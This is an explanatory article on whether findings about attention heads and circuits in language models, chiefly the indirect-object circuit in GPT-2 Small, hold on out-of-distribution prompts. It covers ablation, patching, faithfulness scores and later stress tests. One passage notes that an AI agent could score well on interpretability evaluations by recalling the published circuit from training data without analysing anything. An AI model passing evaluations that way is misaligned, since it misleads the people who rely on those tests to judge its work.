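# How far findings about attention heads generalize: from the inputs studied to out-of-distribution inputs

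## What a claim about an attention head covers

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. At each point in a text, the head selects some of the earlier words and carries information from them to the current position. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what such components compute, have described what many heads do in short phrases such as "moves names" or "suppresses copying".

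Nearly every description of what an attention head does comes from running the model on a particular set of inputs. The set is often narrow, sometimes a single sentence pattern with the names changed, and a head that moves names in that pattern may do something else in a recipe or a court judgment. This matters because one reason to study mechanisms is to better predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out.

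### What a head computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position it produces a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Between input and output, the model keeps a running vector of numbers at each position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. Each layer reads the vector and adds the result of its computation back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because all the layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own. The layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and only the heads move information from one position to another.

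A head works in two steps. It first gives an attention weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and these weights add up to one. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The weight A_ij, which position i gives to position j, comes from comparing x_i with x_j through a matrix W_QK and then normalising. The head next multiplies each x_j by another matrix, W_OV, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

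output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

Researchers call the weights that set A the QK circuit, and the weights that set the written output the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, meaning that once a head attends to a token with a given weight, what it writes depends only on that token's vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to "Mary", and W_OV turns the vector at "Mary" into one that raises the logit of "Mary". The head then pushes the model towards repeating the name, raising the logit nine times as much as it would at a weight of 0.1.

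Saying that a head "moves names" therefore makes two claims. The QK claim is that the head attends to names, and the OV claim is that it raises the score of whichever name it attends to. On a new input, one claim can fail while the other still holds.

A head's weights stay fixed after training, so one can try to work out its function from the matrices alone, without studying particular inputs. Elhage and colleagues did this for transformers with a single layer of heads and no MLPs, where multiplying out the matrices gives tables that cover every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. By one summary statistic, ten of the twelve heads in one such model were copying heads. The researchers cautioned that the statistic shows only that a head copies on average, and that such a head can still lower the score of some tokens it attends to. The tables also revealed behaviour that no one would think to include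 in a description of a head's function. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither its QK half nor its OV half depends on all three words at once.

In deeper models, the tables are not enough. A head in layer 9 reads a residual stream to which eight or nine layers have already added their outputs, so its attention depends on all the preceding text and on what those layers have computed from it. Most evidence about such heads comes from experiments on chosen inputs.

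### Ablation and patching

In these experiments, a researcher changes a component's output and measures how the prediction changes. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small across 100,000 generated sentences of this type. With that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

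Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation, the crudest version, replaces it with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from this method, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts. This removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps information that is constant. Their reference set used the same sentences, but with three unrelated names instead of two names, one of them repeated. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to answer. The experiment therefore involves two choices of inputs, the sentences to test and the sentences used to compute the replacement.

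Resample ablation, or activation patching, takes the replacement value from a run on one other input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one component's output with the saved value. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The method does not detect components that treat the two sentences alike, such as any that register that the text is English.

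Patching activations from an altered prompt into the original tests whether a component is necessary, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the necessity test would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results depend on particular distributions of prompts and do not describe the model outside them.

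### Circuits and the faithfulness score

Heads rarely act alone. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given behaviour; for the Mary-and-John sentence, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. To test a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it and checks how much of the behaviour survives. The usual summary is a faithfulness score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

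f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference over a set of inputs, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and "empty" is the model with every circuit component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty baseline. Scores can also fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that are easy to misread at first, reports a circuit with a faithfulness score of 3.48, which means that the circuit overshot the model it was supposed to reproduce.

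Some researchers use the plain ratio m(C)/m(G) instead. Wang and colleagues in effect did so when they reported that their circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance, a shortfall of 0.46 on 3.56. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, computes the ratio for each prompt and then averages. The choice of formula can change how well a circuit appears to match the model. If a hypothetical circuit has an average logit difference of 3 and the full model scores 4, the plain ratio is 0.75. The normalised f is 0.5 if the empty model scores 2, but 0.875 if the empty model gives the wrong answer the higher logit and scores −4.

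Faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. When they varied such details on known circuits, the scores often changed substantially, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

For generalization, though, it matters more that m is an average over inputs that somebody chose. If a researcher averages the circuit's and the model's results before comparing them, a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots equally on the rest gets a perfect score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this cancellation by measuring the gap between circuit and model on each example and then averaging the gaps, so a lower figure is better. But a rare failure still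 barely changes the average over a large enough set. Rai and colleagues note that circuit-finding methods generally aim for a faithfulness of at least 80%. A circuit that worked perfectly on four fifths of the prompts and recovered nothing on the rest could meet that target, provided the model's own logit difference was about the same on all the prompts.

Researchers normally compute the score on held-out prompts, which were not used to find the circuit. This guards against a result that depends on chance features of the original sample. It does not test a new kind of input, because the held-out prompts usually come from the same generator as the original ones.

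### How wide a claim can be

Researchers use a dataset to represent a task instead of specifying the task formally, as Rai and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave the name "indirect object identification" to the task of working out who receives the drink. A finding about this task is first a finding about the sentences in the dataset studied, but the claim can be widened to cover many other inputs.

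| Range of inputs | What it takes in, for the name example |
|---|---|
| One prompt | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
| One template | The same sentence with other names, places and objects |
| The task in any wording | Passive sentences, three people in place of two, a paragraph between the clauses |
| The training distribution | All kinds of text in the proportions of the training data, very little of it about people handing each other drinks |
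| Rare inputs that training could contain | A play script in which two characters share a first name |
| Inputs that training would almost never contain | Tokens picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary |

Wang and colleagues studied more than one template, but not the task in every wording. Their 15 templates and 100 first names give many possible sentences, with 9,900 ordered pairs of names for each template, but not much variety.

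Whether a finding is "general" or an input is "out-of-distribution" depends on which distribution is meant. An input is out-of-distribution if the named distribution would almost never produce it. The study distribution is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which researchers made and tested a finding. The training distribution is the equivalent for the text the model was trained on. A passive sentence about Mary and John is outside the study distribution of an experiment that used only active sentences, but it is ordinary English and well inside the training distribution. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small has been described on both kinds of distribution. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the logits of the names it attended to in their templates, and later work describes it as suppressing copying across the training distribution.

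A claim that holds on average over a wide range of inputs may not hold on a narrower range within it. A description that accounts for 95% of a head's effect on average over web text may still be wrong about every sentence of some template, because that template makes up a negligible share of the web. If a head does an unrelated job on one text in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts will miss that job about nine times out of ten. Researchers call a head with several unrelated jobs polysemantic, and on a narrow set of inputs it can look exactly like a head with one job.

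Many current models complicate this further because they are trained in stages, each with its own distribution, so calling an input "in distribution" requires naming the stage. Developers first train the model on web pages, books and code, then on dialogue, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal adjusts its weights. Two of the three models that Rai and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are dialogue-tuned. For such a model, a bare sentence about Mary and John, with no user and no request, is normal in the first stage but odd in the dialogue stage. A marker that opens the user's turn is rare on the web but routine in dialogue data. During reinforcement learning, the model also reads its own output, so the distribution drifts as the weights change.

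### Two descriptions that agree until the names trade places

Suppose that at the last word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some head attends strongly to "Mary". One researcher might write that this head attends to the first name, and another that it attends to the unrepeated name. Both descriptions are correct for this sentence. Interpretability researchers call this order of names ABBA, because the names run Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the answer.

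In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the rules "attend to the first name" and "attend to the unrepeated name" both lead to Mary, the right answer. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which changes the order from ABBA to BABA. The right answer is still Mary, but only the second rule leads to her, because the first name is now John.

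If the study distribution contains only ABBA sentences, no amount of data can separate the two descriptions. A million more sentences with fresh names would fit both, as would a held-out test set from the same template. Measuring faithfulness on ABBA sentences would not help either. A circuit that simply promotes the first name, as strongly as the full model promotes the right one, would score 1. On an even mix of the two name orders, its logit difference would be positive half the time and equally negative the other half, so its average and the plain ratio would both be 0. The mix separates the descriptions because it includes sentences on which they disagree. Wang and colleagues included both orders in their templates, so their data would have ruled out a pure first-name rule.

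But there is always another pair of descriptions that the studied inputs can't distinguish. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found a group of heads that steer the name-moving heads away from the repeated name. These heads might pass on the name itself (avoid "John") or its position (avoid the place where the repeated name first appeared). In the template sentences, both instructions rule out the same word whichever name comes first, so watching the model complete more of these sentences would never show which one the heads pass on.

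To separate the effects of the name signal and the location signal, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sentences with the first two names swapped, saved the output of the steering heads, and patched it into the run on the original sentences. In the patched run, the name signal still pointed to John, but the location signal now pointed to Mary's position in the sentence. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. When they reversed the name signal and left the location signal alone, the difference fell only to 1.77. Both signals therefore affect the model's output, and location has the larger effect, which the model's ordinary completions of these templates could not have revealed.

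Researchers can have reason to prefer one description of a head over its rivals without testing every input, because some descriptions are more plausible than others. A careful researcher can often guess which variation in the inputs would make a description fail, but that guess has to be based on something other than the sentences already in the dataset.

### Other inputs and other models

People also use "generalize" to mean that a finding about one model holds in another. Trott (2025) addresses this sense in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as "the same head" in two models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott explains that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If developers retrain the same architecture from different random starting weights, there is no reason to expect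 head 2 of layer 4 to do what it did before. Trott proposes five ways in which heads or circuits in two models might correspond: they might perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Trott tested about the simplest behaviour a head can have, attention to the immediately preceding token. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. The test covered nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Larger models developed it earlier and more sharply. A curve with training step as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation in the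 strongest previous-token attention across all the models. The layer in which these heads appeared was much less consistent.

That is good evidence of generality across models, at least within one family and for one very simple behaviour. It only concerns where the heads attend. Trott ran no ablations, and says that attention patterns alone do not establish a head's function. A finding can also generalize across models without generalizing across inputs, or the reverse. Trott gave all 36 models the same ten English stories. The heads behaved almost identically from one story to the next, which suggests that the finding holds for similar stories, but Trott did not test program code.

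## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small and prompts it was not built from

Miller and colleagues called the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences the most studied in any language model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, still calls the task the most replicated in the field. Most of that work stays close to the original sentences, but two papers from 2024 tested inputs further from them. One used prompts that repeat the right name as well as the wrong one, and the other searched a million pairings of inputs for those on which the circuit and the model behave most differently.

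### How Wang and colleagues found the circuit

GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the generated sentences, although it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so the measured effect includes how later heads respond to the change. Path patching changes the output for only one chosen target. The researchers run the model on an original sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then rerun the original with one head's output taken from the other run and all the other heads frozen, and record the input the target receives. In a final run, they give the target that input and recompute everything after it. If the logit difference falls sharply,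 the route from head to target matters.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out when the final logits were the target (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9). At the last word of the sentence, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The researchers tested the OV half separately by passing name tokens through each head's W_OV matrix. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads the name mover heads.

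The next target was the name movers' queries, the part of the attention comparison that comes from the current position. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect on these queries. They attend from the last word to the second "John", and patching out their signal shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". Repeating the procedure on these four heads led to earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The table lists all 26 heads of the circuit, using the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

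| Class | Heads | Attention | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Copy the name one position forward |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Produce the same repeat signal by another route |
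| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varied | Take over when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last word to names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

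From these parts Wang and colleagues inferred an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

When the researchers ablated all three name movers, they were surprised to find that backup heads took over the copying and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This made them doubt whether a good faithfulness score was enough to validate a circuit, because a circuit could reach 87% of the model's performance and still omit heads that the model uses.

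"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, then checking whether performance fell equally in both. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps. But a search for the sets that produced the largest gaps found one of 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test even on the templates used to find it.

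Wang and colleagues also tested some of the heads on strings of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token attention in the model, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to an earlier copy of the same token. Head 0.10, the third duplicate-token head, did not show up on this test. On web text it mostly attended to the current token, but it attended to an earlier occurrence when the token was a repeated name. Describing 0.10 as a detector of repeated tokens would therefore be too broad, but the same description of 3.0 still held on this very different input.

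### Repeating the right name as well

If a sentence repeats both names, step 2 of the algorithm discards both and leaves no name to output. The original templates can't test this prediction.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the model by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The circuit had helped them find a real weakness, but the model still favoured the right name about three times in four, far more often than one would expect if it had discarded both names and were guessing. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They had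 not analysed that pattern, since it never occurs in their templates, and they acknowledged that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

They ran only the full model on these sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the full model and the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts (IO for indirect object) insert a remark such as "Mary was happy", so each name occurs twice. Their TripleIO prompts add a second remark, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so the right name occurs three times and the wrong one twice. They generated 200 prompts of each kind.

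| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a percentage of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

GPT-2 Small gets worse with each added "Mary", while the circuit barely changes. On TripleIO, the circuit's lead for the right name is more than two and a half times the model's. Although the circuit does better at the task, it fails as an explanation of GPT-2 Small because it doesn't reproduce the model's decline on these prompts.

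GPT-2 Small favoured the right name about 89% of the time on Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO prompts, but 77% of the time on the very similar prompts of Wang and colleagues. One visible difference is that Nainani and colleagues mostly attached the remark to the first sentence with a comma, while Wang and colleagues made it a separate sentence. Whether or not this caused the gap, the model's performance can vary considerably among prompts that repeat the right name.

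### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues found that the way researchers run a circuit explains why this one does so well on sentences its algorithm can't handle. They call the effect S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second occurrence of the subject's name (here the second "John"). On a DoubleIO prompt, the effect works as follows.

1. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads respond to both repeats. The second "Mary" and the second "John" each end up with a signal that the name has occurred before.
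2. The S-inhibition heads, reading from the end of the sentence, can pick up either signal. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two. Some of the suppression therefore falls on "Mary", and her lead shrinks.
3. To run the circuit alone, the researchers mean-ablate everything outside it. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", since the original sentences contain no other repeated name. What these heads do at the second "Mary" counts as outside the circuit, and the ablation overwrites it with an average.
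4. Only John's repeat signal is left. Head 8.6 now gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary".
5. The name movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary", almost every time.

The ablation gives the circuit information that the full model is not given, because choosing which position to leave intact requires knowing which name is wrong. This did no harm in the original templates, where only one name was repeated.

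The attention measurements support this account. In the full model, heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6 treat the two repeats about equally, but in the isolated circuit all four clearly favour the subject. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably explains how the model still gets most DoubleIO prompts right.

### The same heads in a circuit that no longer explains the model

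Nainani and colleagues then looked for a circuit that matches the model on the new prompts. They started with the original circuit and restored connections that the ablation had cut. For DoubleIO, ten connections helped, all from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. TripleIO needed ten more for the third "Mary". The repaired circuits have logit differences of 1.621 for DoubleIO and 0.974 for TripleIO, or 77% and 79% of the model's, compared with 90% for the original circuit on the original sentences. The repair is a large improvement for TripleIO, but for DoubleIO it mostly replaces an overshoot of 29% with a shortfall of 23%.

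Both repaired circuits contain all 26 original heads. The original circuit also contains 92% of the connections in the first and 85% of those in the second. The paper concludes that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", reusing all its components and adding only input connections.

The overlap percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Starting with 110 connections and only adding more guarantees that the original 110 remain, so the overlaps of 92% and 85% are just 110 out of 120 and 110 out of 130. Most heads in the isolated circuit kept their attention within about 0.05 of its value on the original sentences, but this is also weak evidence, because the ablation had removed the signal that would have changed their attention. In the full model, the name movers' attention shifted noticeably more.

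The paper has better evidence elsewhere. The researchers repeated the path patching on the new prompts and measured every head in the model, so they could have found a different set. But the same name movers had the largest direct effect on the output, with no new ones of comparable size, and the same four heads had the largest effect on the name movers' queries. The heads that detect the second "John" also detect the second "Mary", but there their effect on the answer has the opposite sign.

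So the heads' roles seem to carry over if they are described slightly differently. Nainani and colleagues drop the "S" from "S-inhibition heads" because these heads can suppress either repeated name. The original label was accurate on the original sentences only because the subject was the only name that occurred twice. But the larger explanation of how the heads produce the answer does not carry over. The published list of heads and positions no longer reproduces the model's output, and the three-step algorithm predicts no answer where the model usually gives the right one.

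It is only partly clear what replaces the algorithm. The researchers found that both the model and the repaired circuit do better on DoubleIO when "Mary" comes first in the sentence. They traced the difference to head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads, which attends strongly to whichever name appears first and much less to the other. On random tokens, this head had looked like a plain previous-token head. The evidence for its new role is attention patterns and patching effects, and the researchers leave a fuller study to later work.

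It is also unclear why heads 7.3 and 7.9 keep attending to the second "John". They might follow the most recent repeated name or the subject of the last clause. These are the same in every DoubleIO and TripleIO template, since the sentence always ends with John giving or saying something. A sentence that mentioned Mary once more after "John" could help separate the two rules. Simple counting would not explain the results, because a model that suppressed the most frequent name would prefer "John" on TripleIO, while GPT-2 Small still prefers "Mary" on average.

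### Looking for the worst case

DoubleIO changes the sentences, but a circuit may also fail on sentences of the original kind, and an average score can hide such failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for them in three published circuits. The first was the indirect object circuit. The second was the greater-than circuit, also from GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The third was the docstring circuit, from a four-layer attention-only transformer, which predicts the next parameter in the written description of a Python function.

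They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which is how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. If the model is certain of "Mary", a divergence of 5.15, using natural logarithms, means that the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of about 1 in 170.

The test used resample ablation, so each run needed a clean sentence and a corrupted one to supply the replacement values. In the original datasets, the corrupted sentence kept the place and object of the clean one and changed only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso dropped this restriction. They drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs for each circuit and tried every combination, which gives a million pairs that are not all independent. They also derived how many samples a bound on such failures would need. In an appendix, they repeated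 the measurement with pairs matched as in the original datasets.

| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

For the indirect object circuit, the mean KL divergence with free pairing is almost nine times the mean with matched pairs. The researchers defend free pairing because the published explanation never mentions places or objects, so swapping a basketball for a snack in the ablated components should not matter. That is a reasonable challenge to the explanation, but the circuit was built to account for the gap between the logits of two names, and KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary.

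In the worst pair, the clean sentence is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the corrupted one is "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model's top choice is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them", which fits the corrupted sentence, where a third person gives a drink to two others. "Them" is the circuit's top choice in eight of the ten worst pairs. A large part of the divergence may therefore come from the corrupted sentence affecting the output through the ablated components, rather than from the circuit confusing the two names.

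In two of the ten pairs on the list, the circuit's first choice is the right name by a clear margin. That is hard to reconcile with the listed divergences of more than 13, which would require the circuit to give the name almost no probability. The figures for free pairing are therefore best used to compare circuits, not as exact measurements.

The matched pairs are more damaging, even though the numbers are smaller. In all ten of the worst ones listed, the circuit's first choice is the repeated name, where the model correctly gives the other. These are failures at the task itself, on sentences from the original kind of dataset. They are rare: 99% of matched pairs have a divergence of 2.49 or less. (The paper's summary puts the matched maximum at 8.83, while the worst pair on its list scores 7.07.)

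uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that bad cases often involve romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit lie dormant in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. With free pairing, six of the ten worst pairs fit, but four of those six share a single sentence in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and the very worst pair has a basketball. The matched list is more convincing, with a kiss, necklace or ring in eight of ten different sentences. When they grouped the million free pairs by object, kisses and necklaces again did especially badly in the upper tail.

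However, the dataset has only eight objects, and all ten sentences on the matched list come from one template, in which the two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere. The template could matter as much as the object. A direct test would be to find and ablate the supposed romantic components, which the paper leaves for later.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its first choice matched the model's, and its failures were predictable. In the worst pairs, the clean sentence has a late year such as 1694, which allows only a few completions, and the corrupted one has a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to answer "file" even though the clean input had no such parameter. The three circuits differ enough that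 we can infer little about how well one generalizes from results on another.

### How the ablation depends on the templates

Much of the trouble in both 2024 papers comes from how the researchers ablated, or replaced, the components outside the circuit. Researchers normally take the replacement values from the kind of sentences they are studying, so the ablation may remove something else when the sentences change.

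Miller and colleagues had shown how strong this dependence is, even on the original templates. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads at the positions outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, which is closer to that description. The median score then rose well above 100%, so the circuit overshot the full model on the templates it was built from. Scores also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations, and they were higher for sentences in BABA order than in ABBA order. (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) later traced circuits prompt by prompt in GPT-2 Small and found that they fall into separate clusters, one for each order.) Scores on single prompts varied very widely,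 with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

Some of this reflects a choice about what the task is. Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, since all the sentences share it. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit that passes under zero ablation must also include the components that make the model output a name.

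They checked the point on a tiny transformer for which the right answer is known, because its weights were compiled from a short program that computes what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with identical information, so cutting the connection changes nothing and it does not belong in the circuit. The connection does belong under zero ablation, which removes the information, so two different circuits are correct for the same model on the same inputs.

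Applying a circuit to new prompts also means keeping the original decision about what to hold constant. Averaging away the duplicate-token heads' output at other positions was safe on the original templates, but on DoubleIO prompts it deletes half of the evidence that the model uses. A researcher who saw only the circuit's score of 2.722 might take it as a sign of robustness. Comparing it with the model's own score of 2.118 on the same prompts reveals the problem.

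### The circuit as an answer key

More recent work often takes the 2022 circuit as given and uses it to check something else. *CircuitKIT* runs six circuit-finding algorithms on GPT-2 Small and compares the heads they select with the published classes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether a method for finding backup heads can find the eight backup name movers, and adds two sentence templates to test whether the wording matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies how models appear to compensate for ablated parts. It uses the circuit as an outside test because other researchers had already settled the roles of its heads.

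The results above suggest some caution in testing algorithms against the published classes, which describe heads on 15 templates under one kind of mean ablation. An algorithm that uses different prompts or a different ablation could disagree with them without being wrong. The circuit is also well known, so an AI agent that can reproduce it from training data may score well without having analysed anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that do this kind of analysis, quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes and correctly names 5.8 and 6.9 as induction heads. The answer also credits the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

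Even the model's measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for signs of failure on this task in the model's activations, reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of prompts right, well below the 99.3% reported in 2022. The older figure only requires the model to rank the right name above the wrong one. The newer one probably requires the right name to rank above every other word, though differences in the prompts could also explain some of the gap.

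Some researchers now plan tests on unfamiliar prompts from the start. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits on 100 training sentences, then tests them on 100 sentences of the same kind and 100 with distracting material about objects or places. It also includes a harder version of the task with longer prompts.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in the original kind of sentence. They ran the model on one prompt and replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with those from a second prompt, in which the other name was the repeated one. The replacement counted as a success if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. In GPT-2 Small, no pair of its 144 heads gave a success rate above 90%, but a set of three did. Five other models with the same architecture, trained from different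 random seeds, needed only two heads each. All six models preferred the right name at least 98.9% of the time, so the difference does not show in their accuracy.

The counts of three heads and 26 heads are compatible, because switching the model from one name to the other while the rest of the network runs normally takes far fewer heads than producing the answer with the other heads ablated. He et al. computed their success rates exactly, but only over a fixed population of 2,048 prompt pairs in which one name is repeated. The smallest sufficient set could well be different on DoubleIO prompts, where head 8.6 divides its attention between two repeated names.

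## Whether one task has one circuit

Nainani and colleagues started from the 2022 circuit and measured how much of it survived on DoubleIO prompts. Another approach is to search from scratch on the changed prompts, then check whether the circuit found on one kind of prompt works on the other. Automated search makes it practical to do this many times, and several groups did so in 2026. Some found that a modest change to the prompts could produce circuits that fail on each other's prompts. Others found that circuits with few connections in common did the same job almost equally well.

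### Circuits found on reworded prompts

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven of indirect object identification, five of addition, three of completing a repeated sequence of names, and 17 of entity binding, in which the model has to recall what is where. For example, after reading that medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, the model has to complete a sentence about the contents of box D. The variants changed the wording, the number of people or boxes, or the kind of label, but not the rule for getting from the input to the answer.

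For each variant, the researchers scored every connection between components with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate how much patching a connection would change the answer. They averaged the scores over 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of connections, or about 1,600 in GPT-2 Small. They then ran each circuit on 200 new prompts of its own variant and on 200 prompts of a variant that differed in one respect. If f(C_i, D_j) is the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on variant j's prompts, the cost of using the foreign circuit is

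shortfall from i to j = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

The researchers counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 points, on a scale where a faithfulness of 1 is 100 points.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
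| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, though sequence completion transferred every time. Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, and GPT-2 Small was left out of that task because it performs it too badly. The totals therefore mostly reflect entity binding in two other models.

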